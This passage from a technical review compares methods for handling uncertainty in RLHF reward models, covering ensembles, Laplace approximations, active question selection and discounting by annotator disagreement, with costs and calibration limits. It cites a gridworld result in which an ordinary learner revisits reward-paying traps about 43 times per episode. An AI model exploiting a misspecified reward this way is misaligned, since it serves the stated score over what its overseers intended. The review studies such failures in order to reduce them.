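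The ordinary method also faced an unusually hard task, because each run trained on a single reward model, and these models predicted only 58.6% of new human choices correctly on average. A developer with all 20 models could train on their average, which is also a point estimate, but the experiment didn't test this. The percentages don't measure the size of any improvement in the policies. The paper gives the number of Qwen runs behind each percentage as 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another.

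### Letting the reward model choose its questions

A developer can also use the learner's uncertainty to decide what to ask. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply a Laplace approximation to a reward model's last layer (about 512 parameters). To choose a pair of responses, the method draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival using a setting α, which balances uncertainty against strength: 0 favours the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain, and 1 favours another strong response.

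PairRM, a published model that compares responses, stood in for the overseer. After 1,400 comparisons, ordinary training with randomly chosen pairs predicted 56.1% of new choices correctly, averaged over three runs. The new method predicted between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on α. After 3,500 comparisons, ordinary training predicted 54.9% and the new method between 58.7% and 63.5%, but these figures come from a single run. Ordinary training did slightly worse with 2.5 times as much data, which suggests that chance affects these figures by a point or more.

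All five values of α did better than random pairs in both experiments, so choosing which pairs to ask about probably helps. It's less clear that the uncertainty is responsible, because the method always includes a response it predicts will be good, and an ordinary reward model could do that too. The experiments don't include a comparison with a point-estimate reward model that picks its own high-scoring pairs.

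PairRM is a fixed model with no spread in its values, so these tests don't show how the method would handle an overseer who is uncertain about their own preferences.

### Penalizing disagreement between annotators

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* comes closest to modelling uncertainty in the feedback itself, because it divides its score by a term for annotator disagreement as well as one for model disagreement. The three annotators are simulated, and their answers include random noise and systematic differences. The ground truth is the goal the experimenter chose for each simulated task.

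In the three-trap grid described earlier, each visit to a trap earns the agent 4, while reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. An ordinary learner visited traps about 43 times per episode. The stated reward encourages this because, with the paper's discount factor of 0.95, returning to a trap every second step is worth about 41, far more than the goal. The new method can avoid the traps only if its uncertainty is higher there than elsewhere. Whoever programs the annotators in a simulation can arrange that, but in real use the worst traps may be those that fool every annotator in the same way.

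The reported numbers also vary. For the same grid size and the last 100 episodes of training, the new method visited traps 10 times in one comparison and 274 times in another. In both, that was about 93% fewer visits than an ordinary learner made, so the direction of the result is consistent.

The paper also reports that safety violations stayed near zero when the annotations had 10 to 30% added noise. This result is useful evidence about random elicitation error, but not about annotators who want different things.

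### The missing overseer

| Study | Stand-in for true values | Uncertainty measured | Use made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold reward model | Learner's | Penalized |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Other models | Learner's | Combined the scores of several reward models |
| *RewardUQ* | RewardBench labels | Learner's | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Scores in three datasets | Elicitation error, value spread and disagreement, combined | Selected reliable predictions |
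| Banerjee and colleagues (2025) | Larger reward model, or midpoint of a chatbot's range | Learner's, or predicted disagreement between people | Strengthened the KL penalty |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2024) | AlpacaFarm reward model | Learner's | Reduced the size of updates |
| Cercola and colleagues | PairRM | Learner's | Chose questions |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* | Goals set by the experimenter | Learner's, and disagreement between simulated annotators | Penalized both |

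None of the papers described here reports asking the same overseer the same question twice, so their experiments can't separate elicitation error from a spread of values within one person. None also reports fitting both a probability distribution over utilities and a set of utilities to the same answers. The closest comparison is the test by Pan and colleagues, in which the best model-based and interval-based rivals almost tied. But each of those intervals, like the bounds in *RewardUQ*, surrounds a single score and isn't a set of utilities.

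### Costs, and when a point estimate is enough

The reward models in an ensemble can share one language model, which saves compute and memory. To measure disagreement, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) first trained one reward model for 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then froze its language model and trained ten small scoring layers on top, which took another 7 hours. This ensemble needed about 9 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate models. However, all ten layers work from the same representation of a response, so they will share any error in it. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of this kind are the least useful.

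The arbitrary constants that can distort a variance penalty are large in practice. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the ten layers' scores for the better response had a median variance of 4.44, but the gap between their scores for the two responses had a median variance of only 0.01. *RewardUQ* avoids much of the problem by pulling each ensemble member's average reward towards zero during training.

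Estimating uncertainty from a very small ensemble can do more harm than ignoring it. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues (2024), ignoring uncertainty made the policy worse 3.4% of the time. Dividing by the exact variance lowered this to 0.8%, and dividing by a variance estimated from five models lowered it to 2.3%. With three models it rose to 5.2%, because the variance estimate was too unreliable.

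Gaussian processes need the most computing resources. Cercola and colleagues compared one with their neural network on a standard test function with ten inputs, using simulated answers. The Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000.

Calibration matters most during reinforcement learning, where it is also hardest to check. Conformal prediction's guarantee that its ranges contain 90% of scores holds only if new responses resemble the data used to set the ranges, and reinforcement learning by design moves the policy away from those data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift during training could make their ranges unreliable. They suggest recalibrating as training proceeds, which would require new judgements from people. The tests in *RewardUQ* also use a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a policy being trained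 to raise the reward.

In several situations, a point estimate does about as well as an uncertainty-aware reward model. If every reward is equally uncertain, dividing by the variance changes only the scale, and the simulations gave identical results. With Pythia-1.4B and a KL limit of 1, the policy got worse 16.3% of the time with the new method and 16.2% with ordinary training. Caution also helps less when the reward model is more accurate. In the regret experiments, the methods performed similarly once the reward model agreed with the gold model on 95% of pairs. For a developer who can make only one improvement, the comparison in *RewardUQ* suggests prioritizing a starting language model already tuned on preferences over the choice of method for estimating uncertainty.
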